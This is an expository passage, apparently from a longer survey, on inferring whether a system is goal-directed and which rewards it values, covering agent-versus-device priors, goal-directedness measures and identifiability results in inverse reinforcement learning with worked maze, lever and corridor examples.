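The mixture's negative log likelihood can exceed that of the correct program by at most $\ell^* \ln 2$, which is about 69 for a 100-bit program. This limit stays the same however many steps the observer watches, so the initial bias matters less and less per step. Orseau and colleagues suggest the same kind of prior for goals. No computer can calculate such a prior exactly, so practical versions need approximations.

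The universal prior also makes it harder to tell agents from devices. A programmer can write a planner that takes the description of a goal and returns the best move in any situation. Together, the planner and the goal form a program that maps inputs to outputs, which is a device. If the planner takes $k$ bits, the device mixture contains a copy of every agent, with its weight divided by about $2^k$. The odds in favor of "agent" can then never exceed roughly $2^k$, however long the observer watches. The value of $k$ depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for planning, $k$ would be close to zero, and the two descriptions would hardly differ.

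This didn't happen in the grid because the devices there have access only to their last move and the cell in front of them, too little to plan a route. Orseau and colleagues mention that a prior that also penalizes programs for their running time could keep planners from being counted among the devices. But their method doesn't penalize agents for the time they spend planning, so nearly everything might then look like an agent. They suggest correcting for this, for example by squaring the weight of each goal, to $2^{-2\ell}$, but their argument doesn't determine how large the correction should be.

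Devices can also be rewritten as agents. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove that every deterministic behavior is the only optimal one for some combination of a goal and beliefs about the environment. One combination that always works is for the system to believe that acting any differently would remove all chance of success. McGregor and colleagues point out that this is a challenge for Orseau and colleagues' method, because being optimal for some goal can't distinguish agents from devices.

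A prior that favors short descriptions partly answers the challenge. A goal that spells out the triangle's behavior move by move is about as long as a list of the moves, so it has no advantage over describing the triangle as a device. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such a goal would rarely if ever be a fruitful explanation, though their framework can't yet rank one attribution above another. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes checking whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with a given set of beliefs and goals, without comparing that interpretation to a device description. The check gives a clear yes or no for each interpretation, but it doesn't help an observer choose among several that pass.

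### Random goals instead of a list

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, replace the list of balloons with reward functions drawn at random. They score a policy by how much more likely it is to turn up as an optimal policy for a random reward than as a policy picked at random:

$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{optimal for a random reward})}{P(\pi \mid \text{picked at random})}$$

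Going through all possible rewards would take too long, so they train a classifier on equal numbers of both kinds of policy. If the classifier gives a probability $p$ that a policy came from a random reward, the score is $p/(1-p)$. For example, a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4.

In decision problems with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue to whether a policy was optimal for some reward was how often it chose actions that led straight back to the same state. Optimal policies did this less often, and they tended to pass through states with more exits. The score doesn't depend on anyone's list of goals, but it indicates only whether a policy looks optimal for some reward, not which one.

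Xu and Rivera also tried the idea on a language model, Meta's Llama-2-7B. They use sparse rewards, which are given in only a few states, as a stand-in for simple goals. To roughly imitate sparse rewards, they fine-tuned some copies of the model on math problems using one random token (a word or piece of a word) from each text, and other copies using all the tokens. A classifier that read the models' internal activations could separate the two groups, even when tested on copies fine-tuned with a different set of math problems. It placed copies trained on ten tokens in between. The classifier therefore seems to detect something about how sparse the training was. The experiment didn't test whether the one-token copies pursued goals any more than the others did.

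### Is there a fact of the matter?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measure of it shows only how well a formal model fits the system. One of their reasons is that goals can be more or less specific. A tennis player who wins a match may have wanted to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win within a certain number of minutes. They mostly criticize Xu and Rivera's classifier and maximum-entropy goal-directedness, a measure based on causal models, but the argument also applies to the triangle.

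Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to find goals inside small neural networks. They trained up to 1,000 networks, each on one of two tasks, and tested whether a classifier could predict a network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance. This doesn't refute Xu and Rivera's result, because their classifier used activations from copies of a single model rather than the raw weights of separately trained networks.

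Orseau and colleagues had already acknowledged that the classification isn't objective. They call the definition of agency "relative" in their subtitle and describe the choice between agent and device as observer-relative. They also call the resulting probability subjective, because it depends on the observer's biases and background knowledge. The straight-moving triangle shows how large that dependence can be.

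In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) list four things an observer has to settle before calling a system an agent: where its boundary lies, what counts as the source of its actions, what counts as a meaningful goal, and what counts as adapting to its inputs. Even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees has a goal if "set the temperature to 20 degrees" counts as one. In the grid, the experimenters settled all of this in advance. They decided that the triangle was the system, its moves were its actions, and the balloons were the only goals worth considering.

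Abel and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. As Dennett puts it, an observer is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it then works is "perfectly objective". Two observers who use the same lists and priors will calculate the same odds, 940 to 1. If their lists differ, they can still check who better predicts the triangle's next moves.

Dennett imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every finger movement from physics alone, without thinking of the broker as wanting anything. He argues that they would still be missing something real, because the broker could have ordered the same shares through countless other movements, with the same effect on the market. Likewise, many routes through the grid end at the magenta balloon, and the goal is what they have in common.

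Rajcic and Søgaard are willing to accept the measures as useful heuristics if researchers are open about the assumptions and use the measures only where they fit, so the two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Their tennis example still shows a problem that a relative definition doesn't solve. "Reach the magenta balloon" and "reach the last square before the magenta balloon" predict the same moves until the triangle reaches that square. If both goals were on the list, the moves up to that point could make it nearly certain that the triangle was an agent without showing which of the two goals it had.

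## A square on the way to another: goal or side effect in a maze

Amin and Singh describe a maze that raises the same kind of question as the last square before the triangle's balloon, and show how an observer who can move the walls could answer it. From any starting point, their agent takes a shortest path to a square called $x$, and some of these paths pass through another square, $y$. Perhaps the agent values only $x$, and crossing $y$ is a side effect of getting there. Or perhaps it also values $y$, though less than $x$, and takes a shortest path through $y$ whenever there is one.

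In Amin and Singh's example, the observer watches the same agent in a maze with different walls and learns that $y$ is rewarding after all. In a further maze, $y$ is at most four steps away and $x$ at least eleven, and the agent goes to $y$ rather than $x$. The agent can stay on a square and collect its reward at every step, so the main disadvantage of choosing $x$ is that its rewards start later. If the delay is seven steps and the discount factor is 0.9, the choice also shows that $y$'s reward is at least $0.9^7$, or about 48 percent, of $x$'s.

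### Refusing a detour

An agent's refusal to go out of its way for $y$ is weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent's discount factor is 0.9 and that it receives each square's reward only once, on arrival. Square $x$ is worth 10, and the trip ends there. The direct route reaches $x$ in four steps. A detour reaches $y$ after two steps and $x$ after six. If $y$ is worth $r$, the two routes have these values:

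$$\text{direct: } 0.9^4 \times 10 \approx 6.56$$

$$\text{detour: } 0.9^2\, r + 0.9^6 \times 10 \approx 0.81\,r + 5.31$$

Arriving at $x$ two steps later lowers the agent's return by about 1.25, and the reward at $y$ raises it by $0.81\,r$. The detour is therefore better only if $r$ is greater than about 1.54.

If the agent takes the detour, the observer learns that $y$ is worth at least 1.54 to it. If the agent goes straight to $x$, the observer learns only an upper limit on the value of $y$. Since $y$ could still be worth 1.5, nothing, or minus 20, the observer can't conclude that the agent is indifferent to it.

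The observer can narrow the range by moving the walls again. If the detour takes eight steps instead of six, the agent will take it only if it values $y$ at more than 2.79. An agent that accepts the six-step detour and refuses the eight-step one values $y$ at between 1.54 and 2.79. To test for a weaker interest in $y$, the observer can move $x$ farther away, because a delay takes less value from a distant reward. With $x$ ten steps away directly and twelve by way of $y$, the threshold falls to 0.82. But the threshold never reaches zero, so an agent that refuses a longer route may still have a very slight interest in $y$.

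A maze with two equally short paths to $x$, only one of them through $y$, can show that an agent doesn't value $y$. An agent that always acts optimally and gives $y$ any positive value must take the path through $y$. If such an agent takes the other path, it gives $y$ zero or negative value. If it goes through $y$, the observer can't tell whether it values $y$, because an indifferent agent might have picked the same path.

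These thresholds also depend on how the agent discounts later rewards, so the observer must know this to calculate them. In the original maze, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would make the detour if $y$ were worth more than 0.20, while one with a discount factor of 0.8 would make it only if $y$ were worth more than 2.30.

### Ng and Russell's conditions

To find all the rewards that fit a complete policy, an observer has to compare actions in every state. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell show that these comparisons form a set of linear inequalities. For a reward that depends only on the state, a policy $\pi$ is optimal if and only if every action $a$ satisfies

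$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \geq 0$$

Here $R$ is a column of numbers, one reward for each state. $P_a$ is a table of the probabilities that action $a$ leads from each state to each other state, and $P_\pi$ is the same table for the actions the policy chooses. $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ equals the sum $R + \gamma P_\pi R + \gamma^2 P_\pi^2 R + \dots$, which gives the value of starting in each state and following the policy. Multiplying it by $P_\pi - P_a$ gives the difference between the expected value of the next state under the policy's action and under action $a$. The inequality has to hold in every state, so that the agent could not do better by choosing $a$ in any state.

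For example, take a corridor of three squares, with a start square, then $y$, then $x$. In each square the agent can step forward or stay, and at $x$ a wall blocks the way forward. The agent steps forward until it reaches $x$ and then stays there. As in Amin and Singh's maze, it collects a square's reward at every step it spends there. With a discount factor of 0.9, the conditions become

$$r_y \leq r_x \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_{\text{start}} \leq 0.1\,r_y + 0.9\,r_x$$

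If the start square is worth 0 and $x$ is worth 10, then $y$ can be worth anything from $-90$ to 10. The agent may like $y$ as much as $x$, or it may strongly dislike $y$ and accept one step there to reach $x$.

Each inequality keeps the possible rewards on one side of a flat boundary. The rewards that fit the policy satisfy every inequality, so they form a single region with flat sides. This region always contains the constant rewards, which fit any behavior. If every square has reward $c$, every square has value $c/(1-\gamma)$, and the left side of Ng and Russell's condition is zero.

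Requiring the observed policy to be the only optimal one excludes constant rewards. Skanda Vaidyanath notes in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of Ng and Russell's paper, that this excludes very little, because rewards arbitrarily close to zero still fit. In the corridor, a reward of 0.001 for $x$ and zero for the other squares would still fit.

Ng and Russell therefore propose a rule for choosing one reward from the region. The rule favors rewards that make the observed actions better than the next-best ones by a large margin, and subtracts a penalty, $\lambda$, for each unit of reward, positive or negative. Suppose rewards in the corridor must lie between $-10$ and 10. With $\lambda = 1.5$, the rule gives 10 to $x$ and 0 to the other two squares, which would make crossing $y$ a side effect. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it gives 10 to $x$ and $-10$ to the others, so the agent seems to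 dislike $y$. With $\lambda$ above 1.9, it gives 0 to every square. The agent behaves the same way in all three cases, so the inferred rewards differ only because the observer chose a different $\lambda$.

### Representational and experimental unidentifiability

Amin and Singh use "representational unidentifiability" for ambiguity that no experiment could remove, such as the choice of units, and "experimental unidentifiability" for ambiguity that the right environment would remove.

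Rewards of 0, 2 and 10 for the start, $y$ and $x$ differ from 1, 1.2 and 2 only in this representational way. Amin and Singh convert rewards to a standard form by subtracting the lowest reward and dividing by the range, which gives 0, 0.2 and 1 in both cases. They prove that two rewards have the same optimal policies in every environment if and only if they have the same standard form. Rewards of 0, 0 and 1 have a different standard form. An agent with these rewards behaves the same way in the corridor but would behave differently in some other maze, so here the ambiguity is experimental.

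Amin and Singh also count the constant reward as representational. An indifferent agent may act exactly like one that wants $x$, so a method that always recognized indifferent agents would sometimes be wrong about agents with real objectives. Amin and Singh require a method to be right only about agents whose reward isn't constant.

An observer can remove part of the representational ambiguity by adding a reward of known size. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model an agent that maximizes the sum of its own unknown reward and a known reward for the current task. If the agent gives up a three-point bonus to be at $y$, then $y$ must be worth at least three points on the same scale. Doubling the unknown reward would now change some of the agent's choices, so only an added constant remains undetermined. But the method assumes that the agent adds the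 bonus to its own reward at face value.

### An experimenter who can set any dynamics

Amin and Singh imagine an experimenter with complete control over the environment, who can decide where every action leads, including jumps from one corner of the maze to another. They show that such an experimenter can recover the reward, up to its standard form, in few experiments.

The experimenter begins by finding the best and worst squares. To compare squares $s$ and $s'$, the experimenter places the agent at $s$ and lets it either stay or move to $s'$. If it stays, $s$ is worth at least as much to it as $s'$. The experimenter can pair up the squares and compare every pair in a single experiment, then repeat with the winners, as in a knockout tournament. With 100 squares, seven rounds are enough to find the best square, and another seven to find the worst.

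Next, the experimenter uses gambles to place the other squares on a scale from 0 (the worst) to 1 (the best). From each square, the agent can stay where it is or accept a gamble that sends it permanently to either the best or the worst square. Suppose that $y$ is worth 2, the best square 10 and the worst 0. The agent accepts a gamble with a 50 percent chance of the best square, worth 5 on average. It also accepts a 25 percent chance, worth 2.5, but refuses 12.5 percent, worth 1.25, and then 18.75 percent, worth 1.875. After these four choices, the experimenter knows that $y$ lies between 0.1875 and 0.25 on the scale. Its true position is 0.2.

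Each further gamble halves the interval, and one experiment can offer a different gamble in every square, so seven experiments place all the squares to within 0.01. For 100 squares, the whole procedure takes about 21 experiments. In general, the number of experiments is of order $\log(d/\epsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\epsilon$ the largest acceptable error. Unlike the detours, these choices don't depend on the discount factor, because the agent always compares staying in one square forever with staying in another.

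### When the observer can only move walls

Amin and Singh consider complete control unrealistic, so they also tested an observer who can only add and remove walls in a 10-by-10 grid. In each simulation, one random square was worth 10, five squares were worth 1, and the other 94 were worth nothing. The agent had a discount factor of 0.8. In each maze, the observer saw the agent's whole policy, meaning what it would do from each of the 100 squares. The error was the largest difference between the true and estimated reward of any square.

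For comparison, Amin and Singh applied Ng and Russell's rule to single mazes. They tried 100 random mazes with a range of values for $\lambda$, and even the best combination had an average error above 5. That is worse than guessing 5 for every square without watching the agent, which would give an error of exactly 5.

The methods that used a series of mazes did much better. Two of them chose mazes at random. A third, which Amin and Singh call greedy, identified the rewards that still fitted everything the agent had done. It then searched for a maze that would eliminate as many of those rewards as possible, even if the agent responded in the least helpful way. In practice, it compared ten random mazes per round and used 1,000 sample rewards to estimate the size of the remaining set.

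| Method | Mazes observed | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Best single-maze method | 1 | above 5 |
| Better of the two random methods | 25 | 0.97 |
| Greedy | 16 | 0.97 |
| Greedy | 25 | 0.27 |

An observer who found the square worth 10 but missed all five smaller rewards would have an error of 1. The random methods' average is no better than that. An error of 0.27 is small enough to tell a square worth 1 from one worth nothing, which determines whether a square like $y$ counts as a goal or a side effect. Amin and Singh suggest that the random methods stopped improving because typical random mazes no longer provided new information.

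The simulations favored these methods in one respect, because the true rewards were zero almost everywhere. All three methods chose a final estimate using an extended version of Ng and Russell's rule, which includes a penalty that favors such rewards. It might be harder to infer the rewards of an agent with mild preferences about dozens of squares.

### Mistakes and changing objectives

The observer can combine evidence from several mazes only if the agent has the same objective in all of them. Suppose the agent accepts a detour that is worthwhile only if $y$ is worth more than 1.54, then loses interest in $y$ and refuses a detour that would be worthwhile if $y$ were worth 0.82. With $x$ worth 10, no value of $y$ fits both choices. Because a constant reward fits any behavior, a method that assumes perfect choices might conclude that the agent doesn't care about any of the squares.

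A single mistake by the agent could have the same effect. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), Ng and Russell named suboptimal actions as an important subject for further research. If mistakes are random, an observer can model the agent as noisily rational, although which rewards the observer can't tell apart then depends on the choice probabilities. Systematic mistakes, such as always underestimating the length of a detour, are harder to separate from preferences.

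*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) allows for random mistakes by the agent. The observer also sees only one path through each maze, rather than what the agent would do from every square. In one example, the agent goes to the nearest of three goal squares while avoiding squares of lava. Watching it repeatedly in the same maze would reveal only the nearest goal. After three mazes chosen by the paper's method, the observer had located all three goals and most of the lava.

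Their method looks for the maze in which acting on its current beliefs about the reward would lose the most reward compared with knowing the true one. It therefore doesn't test squares that wouldn't change the best route in any available maze. Amin and Singh's greedy method eliminates as many candidate rewards as it can, whether or not the differences between them affect behavior. The choice between these methods depends on whether the observer wants to know what the agent values or only needs to act well on its behalf.

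### Environments the observer didn't choose

Often an observer can't choose the environments. Amin and colleagues study a learner that proposes a policy for each new task and sees the right one only after making a serious mistake. They prove that the learner makes at most on the order of $d^2 \log(d/\epsilon)$ such mistakes, even if an adversary chooses the tasks. But the learner may never identify the reward. If the same maze comes up every day, the learner can copy the agent perfectly after one demonstration without finding out whether the agent wants $y$.

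Everyday variation can sometimes make it unnecessary to move walls. Rawat and Rust describe a project that estimated people's route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, taking into account traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. A driver who takes the shortest road may not care that it is also scenic. Trips on which the scenic road is longer can help show whether drivers like the scenery enough to drive farther for it.

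More data helps only if it includes choices that rule out some of the remaining objectives. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave an ambiguity that a second environment would remove. It gives an example with two grids. Every reward that fits the agent's behavior in the first grid also fits its behavior in the second, but not the reverse, so an observer who had already watched the agent in the first grid would learn nothing more about its reward from the second.

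Larian and colleagues also tested how much the choice of environments matters, using 50 small grids and keeping ten for testing. A program chose which of the remaining grids to use for demonstrations. The rewards learned from its selection led to optimal behavior in all the test grids, while demonstrations picked at random gave worse results with the same number of queries. The random demonstrations came from slightly more grids on average (5.2 compared with 4.3), so the advantage didn't come from seeing more environments. But the program had access to the true reward when it chose the grids, whereas an observer still trying to find out whether the agent wants $y$ has to choose mazes without it.

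## A lever with two outcomes: rewards that agree until the odds change

In most of the mazes, each step had only one possible result. When an action can have more than one result, an observer may know exactly how much an agent values the action but not which result the agent wants.

Suppose an agent can pull a lever or take a safe option worth 0.9. The lever leads to outcome 1 or outcome 2, each with probability one half. If outcome 1 is worth 2 to the agent and outcome 2 is worth nothing, the lever is worth 1 on average, so the agent pulls it. But the lever is also worth 1 on average if the two outcomes are worth 0 and 2, 1 and 1, or 10 and −8.

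A noisily rational agent's choices don't separate these pairs either. With $\alpha = 5$, it pulls the lever 62 percent of the time in all four cases, because the probability of pulling depends only on the average reward. Watching which outcome follows doesn't help, since chance determines the outcome.

Now someone adjusts the lever so that outcome 1 has a probability of 0.9.

| Worth of outcomes 1 and 2 | Lever at even odds | Lever at the new odds | How often a noisy agent now pulls |
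|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 1 | 1.8 | 99% |
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 3% |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 62% |
| 10 and −8 | 1 | 8.2 | almost always |

An agent that wants outcome 2 now prefers the safe option, while one that wants outcome 1 pulls more than before. An agent with rewards of 1 and 1 doesn't care which outcome occurs, and one with rewards of 10 and −8 had been accepting an even chance of something it strongly dislikes. The observer couldn't have learned any of this from the earlier behavior, however long the record. (As with the muffled robot, this works only if the agent knows about the change.)

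### Moving reward between outcomes

Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the successor state, the state that an action leads to. Let $R(s,a,s')$ be the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and ending up in $s'$. Two rewards differ by successor-state redistribution if every action has the same average reward under both:

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, R_1(s,a,s') = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, R_2(s,a,s')$$

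For the lever at even odds, this allows any two rewards that add up to 2. It also allows any reward for an outcome that an action can't lead to, because that outcome has a probability of zero in the sum. For example, if the lever never leads to a third outcome, the reward for that outcome could be positive or negative.

Skalse and Abate give a similar example with a slippery grid. An agent that tries to move right goes straight right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. One reward could give 1 for each of these three moves to the right. Another could give −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one, which also averages 1. If moves to the left have the opposite rewards, an agent with either reward tries to go right on the slippery grid. On a grid without slipping, the agent with the second reward goes left.

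### A reward halfway along a corridor

Reward can also move from one step to another. Suppose an agent walks a corridor from S through M to G. It gets 10 for the step into G and nothing for the step into M. With a discount factor of 0.9, the trip from S is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$.

Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and changes the reward to

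$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. If M has a potential of 5 and the other two states have none, the new rewards are

$$\text{S to M: } 0 + 0.9 \times 5 = 4.5 \qquad\qquad \text{M to G: } 10 - 5 = 5$$

The trip is still worth $4.5 + 0.9 \times 5 = 9$. But the agent now seems to want M, although under the original reward it only passes through M. With a potential of −5, the rewards would be −4.5 and 15, and the agent would seem to dislike M.

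Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by that state's potential. The differences between actions stay the same, so neither an optimal agent nor a noisily rational one would behave differently. For example, the agent gains nothing by walking back and forth between S and M. Entering M gives it 4.5 each time, but stepping back to S gives it −5, so the discounted total for a round trip is $4.5 - 0.9 \times 5 = 0$.

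Moving the walls wouldn't expose the shaping either. Shaping leaves the best actions unchanged whatever the transition probabilities, provided that the discount factor stays the same. The 4.5 at M is really an advance on the 10 at G. An observer who read the inferred rewards as a list of goals would wrongly include M, but one who only used them to predict the agent's route would make no mistakes. (The mazes in the previous section didn't allow this kind of shaping, because their rewards depended only on the square.)

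Changing the discount factor can make the two rewards lead to different choices. Suppose S also has an exit that pays 6. At a discount factor of 0.9, the trip down the corridor is worth 9 under either reward, so the agent ignores the exit. At 0.5, the trip is worth 5 under the original reward and 7 under the shaped one, so only an agent with the original reward takes the exit. Skalse and Abate show that when the discount factor changes from $\gamma_1$ to $\gamma_2$, a potential of $X$ at the middle state changes the value of such a trip by $(\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)X$. Here that is $0.4 \times 5 = 2$. If $X$ is large enough, even a tiny change in the discount factor can reverse the choice.

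### What the two kinds of behavior determine

Skalse and colleagues prove that successor-state redistribution and potential shaping account for all the ambiguity in a noisily rational agent's policy, if the observer knows $\alpha$. Two rewards lead to the same policy if and only if some potential $\Phi$ satisfies

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, R_2(s,a,s') = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s')\big] - \Phi(s)$$

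for every state and action. In words, the policy fixes the average reward of each action, apart from a potential for each state.

An optimal agent's policy determines less. Here the observer can choose a new value $\Psi(s)$ for every state, and a reward $R_2$ fits if

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\big] \leq \Psi(s)$$

with equality exactly when $a$ is one of the best actions under the true reward. The best actions have to achieve the chosen value, and the others can fall short of it by any amount. If an optimal agent always pulls the lever, the observer learns only that the lever is worth more than 0.9. The outcomes could be worth 2 and 0, or 500 and 300. A noisy agent's 62 percent shows that the lever is worth 1, because the agent's mistakes reveal how close the two options are.

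The result for optimal agents assumes that the agent sometimes takes each of the best actions. This assumption rules out a constant reward unless the agent takes every action.

### What changes under new odds

The lever's four reward pairs are only examples. At even odds, if outcome 1 is worth $r_1$, outcome 2 must be worth $2 - r_1$. At the new odds, the lever is then worth

$$0.9\,r_1 + 0.1\,(2 - r_1) = 0.2 + 0.8\,r_1$$

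The lever can be worth any number. For it to be worth −5, for example, outcome 1 has to be worth −6.5 and outcome 2 8.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the same is true of every action whose transition probabilities change. For any values assigned to these actions, some reward fits the old behavior perfectly and gives each action its assigned value as its average reward in the new environment. They prove this by solving two linear equations for each action, one for the old odds and one for the new. A solution always exists because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

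The proof works for a change of any size, but a smaller change requires more extreme rewards to have the same effect. If the probability of outcome 1 rises only from 0.50 to 0.51, the lever is worth $0.98 + 0.02\,r_1$. For it to be worth −5, the outcomes would have to be worth −299 and 301. If the observer knows that every outcome is worth between −10 and 10, the lever must be worth between 0.82 and 1.18. The better choice could still change, since the safe option pays 0.9, but the agent couldn't lose much by choosing wrongly. The theorem shows that a misleading reward exists, but it doesn't show that an observer would find that reward plausible. Skalse and Abate describe their analysis as a worst case and suggest that an observer could consider only likely rewards, such as simple ones.

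The full result also requires rewards that depend on the resulting state. If the reward is a single number for each state and action, there is nothing to redistribute between outcomes. But the lever example remains ambiguous even with this restriction. Suppose each outcome is its own state, and the agent collects 2 in outcome 1 and 0 in outcome 2. Giving outcome 1 a potential of 2 and outcome 2 a potential of −2 changes these rewards to 0 and 2, and at even odds the two potentials cancel at the lever. The potential is the one free number per state that Cao and colleagues counted.

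A reward that depends only on the state leaves much less freedom than one that can also depend on the action. Suppose a second lever leads to outcome 1 with probability 0.8, and the agent cares only about which outcome occurs. If we infer from its behavior that the levers are worth 1 and 1.6, outcome 1 must be worth 2 and outcome 2 must be worth nothing. But if the agent may value each outcome differently depending on which lever produced it, there are four unknowns and only two equations.

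### Comparing outcomes directly

An observer could ask the agent to compare "pull and get outcome 1" with "pull and get outcome 2" instead of watching it choose between actions. Skalse and colleagues consider an agent that usually picks the better of two short stretches of behavior, but makes more mistakes when the two are close in value. They prove that unlimited such comparisons determine every reward except those for impossible transitions. At a noise level of 1, an agent with rewards of 2 and 0 for the two outcomes would prefer outcome 1 about 88 percent of the time, while one with rewards of 1 and 1 would choose each outcome half the time.

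An agent that never makes mistakes in its comparisons can reveal less about its rewards than one that sometimes does. Such an agent might rank outcome 1 above the safe option and the safe option above outcome 2. Because this ranking gives only the order of the rewards and not their sizes, it fits both rewards of 2 and 0, which make the lever worth pulling at even odds, and rewards of 1 and 0, which don't.

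These results assume that the agent's answers follow the same reward as its actions. An observer who suspects the agent is answering strategically would still need to see how it acts when the odds change.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and colleagues turn the question of whether the ambiguity matters into a precise condition. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a reward $R$ would produce and $g(R)$ the answer the observer needs. The ambiguity is harmless if

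$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

so that all rewards that fit the data give the same answer. For an observer who wants to know whether to pull the lever on the agent's behalf at even odds, all four pairs give the answer "pull". For one who wants to know which outcome the agent is after, they give different answers even if the odds never change.

In intermediate cases, someone may need to compare two imperfect policies, for example because no available robot performs the task perfectly. Skalse and Abate show that a noisily rational agent's policy contains enough information to rank every policy in the same environment, while an optimal agent's policy generally doesn't. If an optimal agent always pulls the lever instead of taking the safe option or a third option, an observer can't tell which of the other two it prefers.

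### Two discount factors or two environments

The proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments can determine a reward up to a constant also covers two discount factors. Their noisy agent receives a bonus for varying its actions, with a weight of $\lambda$, and its reward depends only on the state and action. The free number for each state is its value $v(s)$. Once the observer has chosen these values, the reward that fits a policy $\pi$ is

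$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

The observer therefore has to find the values $v$, and policies under two discount factors may be enough to do so. In the corridor, let $x$ be the reward for the step into M and $y$ the reward for the step into G, and suppose that the agent can only go forward from M. If the observer knows that the exit pays 6, how often the agent uses it shows what the trip is worth. At discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the original agent's choices give

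$$x + 0.9\,y = 9 \qquad\text{and}\qquad x + 0.5\,y = 5$$

so $y$ is 10 and $x$ is 0. The agent gets nothing for reaching M.

In general, Cao and colleagues require the two situations to be "value-distinguishing". Suppose that $w$ and $\tilde w$ each assign a number to every state, and that

$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\, \tilde w(s')$$

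for every state and action, where the tildes mark the second situation. The condition is that this can happen only if $w$ or $\tilde w$ is the same in every state. Roughly, a change to the reward that has no effect on behavior in one situation must affect it in the other, unless the change just adds a constant. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 equations for 20 unknowns, so the condition usually holds if the actions have sufficiently varied effects. It fails if all the actions do the same thing.

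Even when the condition holds, the estimate may be poor. Suppose an observer misjudges the difference between the lever's values at two settings by 0.05. If the probability of outcome 1 changed from 0.5 to 0.9, the error in how much more the agent values outcome 1 is 0.125. If it changed only from 0.5 to 0.51, the error is 5, more than twice the true difference of 2. Cao and colleagues likewise note that their equations must be well conditioned for the answer to be stable.

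A single environment can be enough if the reward depends only on the state. In environments where each action has only one possible result, Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can move to either in one step from the same state, which may be one of the two, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. The corridor in the previous section, where the agent could stay or step forward, meets this condition. An optimal agent's behavior there was consistent with any reward between −90 and 10 for the middle square. The exact choice probabilities of Cao and colleagues' noisy agent would determine that reward relative to those of the other squares.

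### Deadlines and standing still

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies the same kind of noisy agent over a fixed number of steps. If the result of every action is certain and the agent always starts in the same state, the probability of each path is proportional to $e$ raised to the path's total reward. So if the agent takes one path three times as often as another, that path's total reward is higher by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1.

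A deadline helps distinguish the two rewards because potential shaping cancels only if the agent later leaves the state it entered. With one step left, an agent at S gets nothing for stepping into M under the original reward. Under the shaped reward it gets 4.5, and the episode ends before the potential is subtracted. Agents optimizing the two rewards would behave differently just before the deadline.

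An observer can work out the rewards of single steps from the rewards of whole paths only if the paths differ enough. If a mouse in a ring of alternating black and white rooms has to move at every step, all paths of the same length from the same room visit the same number of black rooms. Adding a point to the reward for every black room and subtracting one for every white room would then not change the mouse's behavior. If the mouse can stay where it is, some paths contain more black rooms than others, and the change in rewards would show in its behavior.

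Kim and colleagues turn this into a general condition for environments in which the agent can get from any combination of state and action to any other. With a long enough deadline, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the lengths of all possible round trips have no common factor greater than one. The ring of rooms fails this condition because every round trip in it has an even length. Any environment with a place to stand still meets it, because standing still is a round trip of length one. Kim and colleagues therefore advise neuroscientists who want to infer what a mouse values to build a maze in which the mouse can stay put. Their proof assumes that the mouse plans for the deadline and chooses noisily in a particular way, and it doesn't show that real mice do either.

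Random outcomes can make it impossible to identify an agent's reward from its behavior. In Kim and colleagues' counterexample, each action leads to a completely random state. One state gives the agent 10 points more than the others, but no action makes that state more likely, so the agent acts at random, just as it would if it valued all states equally.

Cao and colleagues extend the positive result to some random environments. They require a condition like Kim and colleagues', and also that each state has at least as many actions with independent effects as possible next states. The original lever fails this second requirement because it has two actions but three possible results (outcome 1, outcome 2 and the safe option). The second lever adds the missing action.

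### The unused gym membership

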